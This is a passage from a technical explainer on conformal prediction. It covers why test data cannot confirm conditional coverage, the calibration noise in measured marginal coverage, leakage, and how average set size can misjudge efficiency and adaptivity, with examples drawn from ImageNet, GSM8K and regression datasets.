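- ℓ(t, a) = 2(1−a)t if a ≥ ½.

For t = 0.1 and a = 0.05, this is 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 0.75 again. The number of test cases does not appear in the formula, so a million cases cannot bring the expected length below 0.75 either.

| True local coverage, the same everywhere | 90% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.975 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
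| 95% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

An interval that attains the 0.75 can convey very little. For example, one such interval is the whole range from 0 to 1 half of the time, and otherwise runs from a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 up to 1. It contains 0.9 with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and its average length is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It is valid for every population with 90% marginal coverage, and constructing it requires no other information. When local coverage is 0.9 everywhere, even unlimited test data can't give a distribution-free interval that is shorter on average than one based on marginal coverage alone.

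The shorter intervals in the last row have the same explanation. If marginal coverage is 99%, then by Markov's inequality at most 5% of inputs have local coverage of 80% or less. The range from 80% to 100% therefore contains the local coverage of at least 95% of inputs, and randomizing its lower end halves the average length from 0.20 to 0.10.

If local coverage varies between inputs, finding the minimum average length requires minimizing over how the permitted errors are distributed. For Method B, if the inputs are nonatomic, the average length is at least 0.25. Test data can establish that the rule covers essentially all easy inputs, since average coverage of 100% allows essentially no misses, so the interval there can shrink to a point. All the permitted errors can then fall in the hard half, where they amount to 10% of inputs and the minimum length is 0.5.

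Estimates of p(x) with a margin of error face a similar limit. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026), for example, trains a model to estimate local coverage and computes the average shortfall from the target. Such an estimate may well be accurate, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that a distribution-free bound on its average absolute error cannot shrink to zero with more data. A bound required to be correct with probability 95% is, with at least that probability, no smaller than the variance of Z at each input, averaged over inputs. If local coverage is 0.9 everywhere, this variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Even an estimate that is exactly right at every input would then need a stated margin of at least 9 percentage points.

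### Test data can refute conditional coverage

Conditional coverage is a claim about almost every input, so a single group with coverage below the target disproves it. Among 1,000 test cases from the five-label problem, about 500 are hard, and Method A covers the true answer in about 400 of these. If local coverage were 90% at every hard input, the expected count would be 450 with a standard deviation of 6.7, so 400 is more than seven standard deviations too low. The tester has to choose the group before seeing which cases were covered, or confirm the low coverage on new cases, because anyone can make a group with low coverage by selecting the cases that were missed.

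Method A's undercoverage affects half of the population and shows up in practically every sample of this size, so the argument with two worlds does not apply to it. Failures can still go undetected if they are scattered too finely for the sample or follow a pattern nobody thought to test.

A tester can detect a violation without naming a group. Braun and colleagues point out that if any classifier predicts Z better than the constant 90% does, local coverage is not 90% everywhere, although the improvement gives only a lower bound on the size of the violation.

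Passing such a test rules out only the failures the test could have detected. In the modified population from earlier, Method B covers 100% of one kind of hard input and 80% of the other. Its coverage is 90% on the hard half and 100% on the easy half, so it would pass a comparison of hard and easy inputs with any number of test cases. Yet a quarter of all inputs have local coverage of only 80%. A tester who separated the two kinds of hard input would find this quickly.

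Confirming conditional coverage therefore requires knowledge beyond the test data. The trivial rule, which returns every answer 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise, has conditional coverage by construction, so it needs no testing. The original Method B has it because the example specifies the label probabilities at every input. In real problems, analysts usually have to assume either that inputs repeat or that local coverage changes gradually.

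### Repeated inputs

If the same input occurs more than once, the sample contains the second observations that distinguish world 1 from world 2. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, worked out how much repetition is necessary. Their measure is the *effective support size* M, the smallest number of distinct inputs that together account for most of the probability. Distribution-free intervals can shrink toward zero length only if M is well below n², the square of the sample size. In that case, the minimum length is of the order of

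M^(1/4) / n^(1/2).

If M is much larger than n², almost every input in the sample is unique, and the minimum length stays constant, as it does for nonatomic inputs. M is compared with n² because n cases form about n²/2 pairs, and the two cases in a pair share an input with probability 1/M if all M inputs are equally likely.

M may be much larger than n, so the intervals can be informative even when most inputs never occur in the sample. Lee and Barber start from a guess for the local coverage, such as 0.9 everywhere, and check it at the inputs that repeat. For an input that occurs exactly twice, with indicators Z and Z′, their calculation reduces to the product

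(Z − 0.9)(Z′ − 0.9).

The mean of the product is (p(x) − 0.9)², the squared error of the guess at that input. In world 1, the product is 0.01 with probability 0.81, −0.09 with probability 0.18 and 0.81 with probability 0.01, which averages to zero. In world 2, it is 0.01 with probability 0.9 and 0.81 with probability 0.1, which averages to 0.09. Chance determines which inputs repeat, so if all inputs are about equally likely, the repeated ones are representative of the rest. A small average over them is evidence that the guess is close for most inputs, including those that never appeared, but it does not rule out a large error at one particular input.

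Thirty yes-or-no characteristics make about a billion possible records. If all were equally likely, 1,000 test cases would almost never include a repeat. A million cases would include about 470 pairs with the same record, and the formula gives 0.18, ignoring a constant factor. Ten characteristics make only 1,024 possible records, and the formula gives the same value with just 1,000 cases. Real patient records lie between these extremes because many combinations of characteristics are very rare, so the effective support size is much smaller than the number of possible records.

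Collecting more inputs without their true answers does not help confirm conditional coverage. Lee and Barber show that their lower bound stays the same even if the distribution of the inputs is known exactly, because the uncertainty is about the answers. Their result offers no way to confirm conditional coverage for photographs and other inputs that practically never repeat.

A hospital can create repeats artificially by grouping its patients into bins, which makes the average coverage in each bin an ordinary proportion. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds averages of any bounded quantity. For a bin with m test cases, it gives an interval with half-width √(ln(2/a)/(2m)) at confidence level 1 − a. A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 test cases per bin, or about 74,000 for 100 equally large bins. These intervals are distribution-free,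 but they apply only to the average coverage in each bin.

### Smooth local coverage

If p(x) changes only gradually, nearby test cases can stand in for repeats. Statisticians describe how gradual the change is with a smoothness exponent β. For β = 1, the difference in local coverage between two inputs is at most a constant times their distance. For β = 2, the slope also changes gradually. If β is known, averaging over a suitable number of nearest neighbors estimates p(x) with an error of the order of

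n^(−β/(2β+d)),

apart from logarithmic factors, as Barber notes in reviewing the earlier literature. Here d is the number of measurements in each input. Confidence intervals of the same order are possible.

The exponent comes from a trade-off between keeping the neighborhood around x small and having enough test cases in it. When β = 1 and we average over all test cases within a distance h of x, coverage in this neighborhood differs from p(x) by an amount proportional to h. Halving this error requires halving h, which leaves the neighborhood with 1/2^d of its volume and about 1/2^d of its test cases. Halving the random error as well requires four times as many cases as the original neighborhood contained. The total number of test cases must therefore increase by a factor of 4 × 2^d.

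| Number of measurements | Data needed to halve the error, β = 1 | Data needed to halve the error, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 8 times |
| 4 | 64 times | 16 times |
| 8 | 1,024 times | 64 times |

With eight measurements and β = 1, reducing the error to a quarter of its size takes about a million times as much data. Less data can be enough if the inputs vary in fewer ways than they have measurements. Barber mentions data that lie on a lower-dimensional surface, whose dimension may replace d in the rate. Under the stronger assumption that p(x) follows a logistic model, in which a weighted sum of the measurements determines the probability, the error is typically of the order of √(d/n), so halving it takes four times the data for any number of measurements.

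Test data cannot verify these assumptions, because a sample looks the same in world 1, which is as smooth as possible, and in world 2, which is extremely jagged. A user who doesn't know β can't simply learn it from the data. Barber cites a 1997 result by Low about intervals for a function's value at a given point. If these intervals must be valid for rough functions, they cannot also shrink at the faster rate when the function is smooth. If they need to be valid only at most of the points, not all, they can shrink faster for smoother functions, but only up to twice the smoothness assumed at the start.

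In classification, local coverage p(x) can also jump even when the label probabilities change gradually from one input to the next. When a label's probability falls from just above 0.3 to just below, the label drops out of Method A's set and local coverage falls abruptly by about 30 percentage points. Averaging over neighbors on both sides of such a boundary gives a value that is wrong on each side. With numerical intervals, local coverage changes gradually if the endpoints and the distribution of the answers both do, so averaging causes less trouble.

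## Marginal coverage as a necessary condition

Test data cannot establish local coverage at single inputs, but they can establish its average over all inputs, which is marginal coverage:

P(Z = 1) = E[ p(X) ].

If p(x) is at least 90% at almost every input, its mean is at least 90%. Conditional coverage therefore implies marginal coverage, and a rule with marginal coverage below 90% cannot have conditional coverage. The size of the shortfall does not determine which inputs have low coverage. If marginal coverage is 88%, local coverage could be 88% everywhere, or it could be 90% for most inputs and zero for the other 2.2%.

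Marginal coverage does not guarantee conditional coverage. Methods A and C have marginal coverage of exactly 90% but only 80% coverage on hard inputs. An analyst who picked the method with marginal coverage closest to 90% would choose one of them over Method B, which overshoots the marginal target but reaches 90% at every input.

### What a check of marginal coverage tests

To check marginal coverage, an analyst computes prediction sets for test cases with known answers and counts how many contain the true answer. The calibration step largely determines the result. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction amounts to choosing the smallest threshold that covers at least a fraction (1−α)(1+1/n) of the n calibration cases. With a 90% coverage target (α = 0.1), 1,000 calibration cases and no ties, the threshold covers exactly 901 of the cases, however bad the model is.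 Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016), in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, therefore take coverage as given and compare conformal methods by how small their prediction sets are.

Coverage on test cases can still miss the target if the code is wrong, if the calibration and test cases are not exchangeable, or if the model was trained on some of the cases.

Checking marginal coverage catches only some coding errors. If a programmer takes the 90th smallest of 1,000 scores instead of the 901st, coverage falls far below 90%. But the check misses the error if the programmer uses the model's probability for a label as the score, instead of one minus that probability. The prediction sets then include the least likely labels first, yet they still reach 90% coverage because the rank argument works for any score that the code computes the same way for calibration and test cases.

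A test set can reveal a failure of exchangeability if its cases come from the population in which the rule will be used. Suppose a hospital's regression model has normally distributed errors, which have become 10% larger since the hospital collected its calibration data. Intervals that used to cover 90% of patients now cover 86.5%. A test set of recent patients would reflect this drop, but a random sample of the old data would not.

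Leakage can raise or lower measured coverage. In the following table, the errors are normally distributed and half as large for cases used to fit the model as for new ones.

| Cases the model has already seen | Measured coverage | Coverage for new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neither calibration nor test cases | 90% | 90% |
| Calibration cases only | 59% | 59% |
| Test cases only | 99.9% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 59% |

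Coverage far above the target is therefore also a warning sign. The rule in the last row is the most dangerous because it passes the check but then fails to cover the outcome for two in five new patients.

Milder leakage occurs when an analyst uses the calibration data to choose between models. In an exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an analyst calibrates two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration cases, which voids the coverage guarantee. The effect grows with the number of models. Suppose 20 models are equally good, their thresholds vary independently, and the analyst keeps the one with the narrowest intervals. With 1,000 calibration cases, that model's coverage averages about 88.2%. A fresh test set can reveal such a shortfall only if the shortfall is large compared with the measurement noise.

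### When a measured 88% is alarming

That noise has two components, because both the calibration sample and the test sample are random.

Let F(s) be the probability that the true answer of a new case has a score of at most s. A finished rule with threshold q̂ then has marginal coverage F(q̂). If the scores are continuous and independent, applying F to the n calibration scores gives n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. Since q̂ is the k-th smallest calibration score, F(q̂) is the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. For n = 1,000 and k = 901, this is Beta(901, 100), with a mean of 90.01% and a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points.

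About 48% of calibration samples of this size produce a rule with true marginal coverage below 90%. Such a rule fails the necessary condition, so analysts have to allow some tolerance. About 2% of samples produce a rule with coverage of 88% or less. Small samples are much riskier. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that with 30 calibration cases, coverage has about a 15% probability of falling below 85%. Marques F. (2023) reports in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that keeping true coverage within one percentage point of 90% with a probability of 95% takes 3,448 calibration cases, and keeping it within half a point takes 13,821.

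A test set of 1,000 cases adds binomial noise, also with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. The two variances add, so measured coverage has a standard deviation of 1.34 points. Marques F. proved that for exchangeable data without ties, the number of covered test cases exactly follows a beta-binomial distribution. The last column of the table uses this distribution.

| Calibration cases | Test cases | Standard deviation of measured coverage | Chance of measuring 88% or less when nothing is wrong |
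|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 8% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 points | 3% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 points | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.4 points | below 0.001% |

With a 90% target, 1,000 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, a correct procedure has a measured coverage of 88% or less about one time in 13, so a result of 88% is no cause for alarm. An analyst who considered only the noise from the test set would put that probability at 2% and might look for an error that does not exist. A result of 86% or less has a probability of about 0.3% and warrants investigation.

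These figures assume independent calibration cases. Ramos and colleagues point out that dependence between cases changes the Beta distribution. At the extreme, if the 1,000 calibration cases are ten identical measurements from each of 100 patients, the threshold varies as if there were only 100 cases, and the first row of the table applies.

Even correct code can produce a rule that covers too few patients. If 880 of 1,000 test cases are covered, the chance that the next case is covered is (901 + 880)/2,001, or 89.0%, by a formula in Marques F.'s proof. The formula pools the calibration and test cases, so the estimate is halfway between 88% and 90%. If 8,800 of 10,000 test cases are covered, it gives 88.2%. The shortfall may come from an unlucky calibration sample rather than a coding error, but the hospital's patients would still get 88% coverage. Recalibrating with more data would fix the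 shortfall in that case.

### Averaging over repeated splits

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend pooling the calibration and test cases, splitting them at random many times, and averaging the measured coverage. The analyst computes the scores once and then reshuffles them, so 100 splits take little time. Averaging over R splits divides the standard deviation of the measured coverage by √R. With 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and 100 splits, the standard deviation falls from 1.34 to 0.13 percentage points. If the target is 90%, an average of 88% would then be 15 standard deviations too low, which almost certainly means the code has an error.

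The averaged check is precise, but it tests very little. When the analyst shuffles a fixed pool of 2,000 distinct scores, each score is equally likely to end up at any position, so the rank argument holds whatever the scores are. Average coverage over repeated splits therefore approaches 90.01% for any 2,000 distinct numbers, including the scores of a model trained on all 2,000 cases. This means repeated random splits cannot detect this leakage, or a change in the patient population since the hospital collected the data.

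Detecting such a change requires a split that resembles actual use, such as calibrating on last year's patients and testing on this year's. Such a split gives only one measurement of coverage, with the full standard deviation of 1.34 points. The drop to 86.5% caused by 10% larger errors would be only 2.6 standard deviations, so a check of this size could easily miss it.

### Guarantees conditional on the calibration data

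The Beta distribution describes how coverage varies between calibration samples. A user can also ask for a lower limit that holds for most samples. For split conformal prediction with independent cases, Vovk's result puts the miss rate of the finished rule at no more than

α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration sample. With 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 5%, the square root is 3.9 points, so coverage is at least 86.1%. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* contains a sharper bound, which takes into account that the indicator Z varies less when misses are rare. It gives about 87.2% for the same numbers. For continuous scores, the exact limit from the Beta distribution is 88.4%.

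A user who wants at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence can choose a slightly higher threshold. With 1,000 calibration cases, using the 916th smallest score instead of the 901st is enough, and it raises average coverage to 91.5%.

Other versions of conformal prediction may lack such a guarantee. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) studies full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate answer. For any distribution with nonatomic inputs, the paper constructs a fitting algorithm that, when the sample is large, has a probability close to α of producing nearly 0% coverage. The marginal guarantee still holds because the other samples lead to nearly 100% coverage. At a 90% target, about one in ten hospitals using this algorithm would get a rule that fails for nearly every patient. Checking marginal coverage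 on fresh cases would immediately reveal this failure, so the check is more informative for full than for split conformal prediction. In split conformal prediction, the calibration scores are independent once the model is fixed, which prevents such extremes.

A rule can meet its target given the calibration data and still undercover hard inputs, as Method A does with a threshold of 0.7. Readers often mistake coverage given the calibration data for coverage given the input, because both are called "conditional" and both are stronger than the marginal guarantee. Vovk writes that split conformal prediction in this form is "not example conditional at all". Bian and Barber likewise call coverage at a given input fundamentally different from the property they study.

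The confusion also arises in current work on language models. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) call one theorem "PAC conditional coverage" (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The probability in this theorem is conditional on the calibration data but averages over all prompts. Another theorem in the paper does concern variation between prompts, using the weighted form of coverage that Gibbs, Cherian and Candès introduced.

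### Uneven coverage in filtering language-model answers

The experiments in this paper, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, show how much coverage can vary even when its average is accurate. Ye and colleagues draw several answers to each prompt from a language model and have a second model, the verifier, score them. The prediction set contains the answers that score below a threshold, and it covers the prompt if at least one of them is correct. For calibration, each prompt's score is the lowest verifier score among its correct answers.

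Ye and colleagues compare ordinary split conformal prediction, which uses one threshold for all prompts, with a version whose threshold depends on the prompt's estimated difficulty. They fit this threshold by quantile regression on features of the prompt. The tests include simulated prompts, school mathematics problems from GSM8K, general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and captions for Flickr8k images. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers the mathematics and knowledge questions, and Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct writes the captions. The table shows coverage over all prompts and in the difficulty group with the lowest coverage, averaged over random splits. For the difficulty-dependent method, it reports the variant with an added safety margin.

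| Data | Target | One threshold, all prompts | One threshold, worst group | Difficulty-dependent, all prompts | Difficulty-dependent, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 90.2% | 57.4% | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 88.8% |
| TriviaQA | 75% | 74.9% | 56.7% | 75.3% | 74.6% |
| Flickr8k | 97% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 97.3% | 95.2% |

A single threshold gives hard prompts too little coverage and easy ones too much. On GSM8K, the problems are divided into fifths by the average verifier score of five sampled answers. Coverage in the worst fifth is 79.9%, not far from the 75% that a 95% overall target would allow if every miss fell there. That fifth contains about 80% of all misses, and coverage in the rest averages about 98.9%. The 79.9% figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points between splits, but its gap to the target is more than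 twice as large.

Marginal coverage of 95.1% also doesn't show that the single threshold is a good filter. On the same GSM8K problems, returning only the answer with the best verifier score covered 96.4% of all prompts and 86.5% of the worst group. The single threshold had lower coverage on both measures, even though it returned an average of 4.7 of the five answers. It can also return an empty set when no answer passes, whereas the simpler rule always returns one.

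On Flickr8k, the single threshold falls 1.4 points short of even its marginal coverage target. The standard deviation between splits is only 0.5 points, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain an average this low. By the standards above, this shortfall is a reason to examine the code and the data.

Difficulty-dependent thresholds make coverage much more even across groups, but on GSM8K the worst group is still six percentage points below the target. The guarantee on GSM8K applies to weights built from a constant, the difficulty measure and its square, and no combination of these picks out just one fifth of the problems. On TriviaQA, the features mark the two groups being compared, and coverage in the worse group is within half a point of the target.

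Most of the improvement on GSM8K comes from letting the threshold vary. Quantile regression without conformal correction reaches 88.5% coverage in the worst group, almost the same as with the correction. The correction matters more in the simulation, where the uncorrected threshold reaches only 84.3%. On GSM8K and Flickr8k, Ye and colleagues form the groups by the same difficulty measure that sets the threshold, so coverage could still be uneven between problems that the verifier scores alike, for example those on different topics.

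## Average set size as a measure of efficiency and adaptivity

Marginal coverage doesn't show whether sets are needlessly large, as the single threshold's are on GSM8K, so most evaluations also report average set size. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2023), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, call size critical to the sets' practical utility. Because conformal theory provides much less information about size than about coverage, they derive estimates and bounds for expected size that an analyst can compute from data.

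People use set size to judge two properties, efficiency and adaptivity. *Efficiency* is how informative the sets are overall. Tibshirani and colleagues define it as the expected size of the prediction set, either a number of labels or a length, so a smaller value is better. *Adaptivity* means giving larger sets to harder inputs and smaller sets to easier ones. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (2025) applies this to groups of examples, requiring the harder of any two groups to have the larger average set.

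Efficiency and adaptivity can conflict. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2020) observes that efficiency calls for small sets, while adaptivity calls for large ones wherever the classifier is uncertain. Recent work such as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) therefore evaluates adaptivity separately from average size.

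### What average size measures well

Average size is easy to measure because it doesn't require the true labels. The prediction set for a new patient depends only on the patient's record and the threshold, so a hospital can compute its size before anyone knows the outcome. Method A returns one label for half of all inputs and two for the rest, so its set size has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a sample of 1,000 unlabelled inputs, the hospital can estimate the average size with a standard error of 0.016 labels.

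Average set size also shows that the trivial rule is inefficient. The rule has perfect conditional coverage, but it returns 4.5 of the five labels on average, compared with two for Methods B and C.

When coverage is equal, average size reflects the quality of the model and the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this with nine classifiers on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 possible labels. One of their scores, APS (adaptive prediction sets), adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate. Another, RAPS, adds a penalty to this sum for labels far down the ranking. They also tried sets of a fixed size, which differed by at most one label between images to make coverage exactly 90%. The table shows average set sizes for four of the classifiers, all at about 90% coverage.

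| Classifier | Accuracy | Fixed size | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 2.42 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 3.14 | 12.3 | 2.57 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 5.72 | 16.2 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

For ResNeXt-101, changing the score from APS reduces the average set size from 19.7 labels to 2.00, with the same model and the same coverage. The APS sets are large because the model's probabilities for very unlikely labels are mostly noise. The true label sometimes ranks far down among these labels, which raises the threshold and adds many of them to the prediction set for every uncertain image.

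The more accurate models have smaller sets with RAPS, but with APS the most accurate model has larger sets than ResNet-18. A large average set size can therefore come from an uncertain model or a poor score, and *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that size alone can't distinguish the two. Average size also depends on the data. On ImageNet-V2, a second collection of photographs, the accuracy of ResNeXt-101 fell to 67.8% and its average RAPS set grew to 6.18 labels.

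For this reason, Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, considers it usually impossible to compare average set sizes across papers unless the model can be replicated exactly. As a partial remedy, Boman suggests choosing the error rate α according to the model's accuracy, for example half of the model's error rate, which would be 12% for a classifier with 76% accuracy. Boman's benchmark averages the set size over all values of α from nearly zero up to the model's error rate.

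Boman also argues that papers need not report coverage, since only chance or a coding error can move it away from the target. But chance variation in coverage noticeably affects size. With normal errors, an interval that covers 88% is 5.5% shorter than one that covers 90%. With 1,000 calibration cases, random variation in the threshold alone gives the interval length a standard deviation of about 3%. If one method's intervals are 2% shorter than another's on a single split, this may be because they cover less. Reporting coverage, or averaging over many splits, guards against mistaking lower coverage for greater efficiency.

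### The smallest possible sets

For a given level of marginal coverage, there is a known limit to how small the sets can be. Write p(y|x) for the true probability of answer y at input x. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that the smallest average size comes from one common threshold:

C(x) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ t},

where t is the largest value that still gives 90% marginal coverage. The proof assumes that no ties occur exactly at the threshold.

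The five-label problem illustrates the reason. In each row of the table, half of all inputs get one more label in their sets, which raises the average set size by 0.5. The rows differ in how much coverage the extra label adds.

| Label added | Its probability | Added coverage | Added average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain label, easy inputs | 1 | 50 points | 0.5 |
| Most likely label, hard inputs | 0.5 | 25 points | 0.5 |
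| Second label, hard inputs | 0.3 | 15 points | 0.5 |
| Third label, hard inputs | 0.1 | 5 points | 0.5 |
| Fourth label, hard inputs | 0.06 | 3 points | 0.5 |
| Fifth label, hard inputs | 0.04 | 2 points | 0.5 |

The coverage gained per label is the label's probability, so adding labels from most to least probable, wherever they occur, reaches 90% with the smallest average size. The first three rows reach exactly 90% at an average size of 1.5. These are the sets Method A produces, so no rule with 90% marginal coverage can have a smaller average size. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same result for numerical answers in their textbook on conformal theory, with probability density in place of probability.

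These results describe the best rule for a known population. Tibshirani and colleagues proved a version for finite samples. They consider every method that guarantees marginal coverage for all exchangeable data, whether or not it uses conformal prediction. For any particular distribution of independent cases in which every answer has positive density, the method with the smallest expected size is a conformal predictor with the score

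s(x, y) = 1 / p(y|x),

which breaks ties at random. This score ranks answers in the same order as Method A's score of 1 − p(y|x).

As in their impossibility proof, Tibshirani and colleagues measure set size by how often a test fails to reject a uniformly random label. An efficient method must therefore reject random labels as often as possible while rejecting true labels at most 10% of the time. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test compares how likely the data are if the label is random with how likely they are if it is true. Here that comparison reduces to 1/p(y|x).

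In practice p(y|x) is unknown, so an analyst has to use a model's estimate. That estimate affects how close the sets come to the minimum size, so average size is a reasonable way to compare scores for the same model.

### Saving size on hard inputs

The optimal rule minimizes average size under a limit on the average error. *Set-valued classification* (2021), a review of methods that return sets of labels, emphasizes that the optimal sets change if the limit applies to the error at every input instead. The smallest set at x is then found by adding labels, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to at least 90%. Method B does this in the five-label problem, where it returns one label for easy inputs and three for hard ones.

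Method B's average size of 2 is not quite comparable with Method A's 1.5, because Method B has 95% marginal coverage and Method A has 90%. To equalize coverage, suppose Method B left out the certain label for one easy input in ten, chosen at random. Its local coverage would then be exactly 90% everywhere, and its average size would be 1.95. Conditional coverage therefore requires 0.45 more labels per input on average in this example. Method A's sets are smaller because they omit the third label for hard inputs, where coverage drops to 80%.

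The same happens with intervals. Tibshirani and colleagues simulated data with normal errors whose standard deviation grows steadily from zero to 0.66 across the input range. They compared the optimal score with the more common one, which divides the error by the local noise level, using the true mean and noise level for both. Dividing by the noise level gives every input the same coverage, apart from sampling error in the threshold, but with 500 simulated cases it produced intervals about 12.5% longer on average than the optimal ones.

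If the thresholds come from the whole population instead of 500 cases, the difference is about 7%. The optimal intervals then cover less than 90% for the noisiest 47% of inputs, and only 77% at the noisiest input. They make up for this with coverage close to 100% where there is little noise. An analyst who ranked the two scores by average length would reject the score with conditional coverage.

Coverage can be even lower for a rare class. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with a single measurement and two classes, one of which makes up 95% of cases. The measurement is normally distributed in each class, with means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At a 90% target, the optimal rule covers 94% of the common class but only about 9% of the rare one. If the rare class is a disease, the rule misses more than nine out of ten patients who have it. Sadinle and colleagues therefore set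 a separate coverage target for each class.

The rule in this example also returns an empty set for about 8% of inputs, so its average set size is 0.92. Always choosing the more likely class would be right 96% of the time. A 90% target allows more errors than that, and the average size is smallest when the rule returns empty sets for the most ambiguous inputs, which makes local coverage zero for those inputs. Sadinle and colleagues suggest filling the empty sets with an ordinary classifier's best guess, or lowering the thresholds gradually until no empty sets remain.

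The ImageNet experiments show a similar effect with a real model. Angelopoulos and colleagues increased the RAPS penalty on labels beyond the fifth until no set contained more than five. For the ResNet-152 classifier, this strongest penalty reduced the average size from 11.2 labels to 2.5, while marginal coverage stayed at 90%. That looks like a large improvement by average size alone, but the largest remaining sets, which went to almost a third of the images, covered the true label only 83% of the time.

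### The same average from different sets

Methods B and C both have an average set size of 2, but only Method B gives hard inputs more labels than easy ones. Average set size therefore can't show whether a method is adaptive.

Reporting marginal coverage alongside average size helps here, since Method B covers 95% of inputs and Method C only 90%. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) explains the gap with a counterpart to the optimality theorem. Among all rules with a given average size, a common threshold on the probabilities has the lowest error rate. For an average of two labels, that rule is Method B. Method C includes a second label for every easy input, where it adds no coverage. However, an analyst who only checks that both methods reach 90% and then compares their average sizes would rate them equally.

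Angelopoulos and Bates recommend plotting a histogram of set sizes. The histogram for Method C has a single bar at two labels, which rules out adaptivity, while the histogram for Method B has equal bars at one and three labels.

A histogram of set sizes can also show that the average is not typical. In the ImageNet experiment without a penalty, the average was about 11 labels, but 58% of images got at most one label. The 2.8% of images with more than 100 labels accounted for at least a quarter of all the labels returned.

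A wide spread of set sizes is usually a good sign, but Angelopoulos and Bates caution that it doesn't prove adaptivity. Suppose a rule for the five-label problem ignores the input's difficulty and returns only the most likely label 40% of the time and all five labels otherwise. It covers every easy input and 80% of hard ones, so it meets the 90% marginal target. Its set sizes are more spread out than Method B's, but easy and hard inputs get sets of the same average size. Detecting this requires knowing which inputs are hard, or whether the sets of each size contain the true answer.

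### Shorter intervals through random empty sets

Average size can even shrink when a rule discards information at random. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two doctors who estimate recovery times. They know from past data that 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells a random 75% of patients "zero to five years" and tells the rest that they will recover immediately.

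Both doctors are right for 60% of patients (for Bob, 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6). Alice's intervals are four years long, while Bob's average 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years. Bob's intervals are therefore shorter on average at the same coverage, but he gives a quarter of patients a useless answer, and a patient who asks him twice may get two different answers.

The general version, which Min and colleagues call the Prejudicial Trick, works with any conformal method. For each new input, it returns an empty set with probability 1−p. Otherwise it runs the original method at the higher coverage level (1−α)/p. With a 90% target and p = 0.96, that level is 93.75%, and overall coverage is 0.96 × 93.75% = 90%. For numerical answers, the trick can return a single point instead of an empty set, since a point also has length zero. Barber and colleagues used the same construction in their lower bound on set size.

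Whether the trick shortens the intervals depends on the cost of extra coverage. Let G(u) be the original method's average length at coverage level u. With u = 0.9/p, the trick's average length is

p × G(u) = 0.9 × G(u)/u.

The trick therefore helps exactly when the length per unit of coverage, G(u)/u, is lower at some level u above 90% than at 90%. For the doctors' 60% target, this ratio is 4/0.6 ≈ 6.7 years at 60% and 5/0.8 = 6.25 years at 80%. If G is smooth, a slope at 90% of less than G(0.9)/0.9 is enough for the trick to help.

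Min and colleagues prove that the trick always fails when the errors are normal. Raising coverage from 90% to 93.75% then makes the intervals 13% longer, so even with 4% of them replaced by empty sets, the average length rises by about 9%. The trick works in their simulation because the outcomes form two clumps, one far above the model's prediction and one equally far below. An interval centered on the prediction has to reach both clumps, and once it does, a little more length adds a lot of coverage.

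They also tested the trick on ten real datasets, where they added a constant error to a neural network's predictions. The table shows the simulated results for p = 0.96 and the results for three of the real datasets, for which p was 0.95.

| Data | Target | Original length | Length with the trick | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two clumps | 90% | 22.894 | 22.614 | −1.2% |
| Simulated, two clumps | 80% | 21.886 | 21.255 | −2.9% |
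| BIKE | 90% | 20.46 | 19.59 | −4.3% |
| MEPS-19 | 90% | 42.34 | 41.92 | −1.0% |
| FACEBOOK-2 | 90% | 20.97 | 21.01 | +0.2% |

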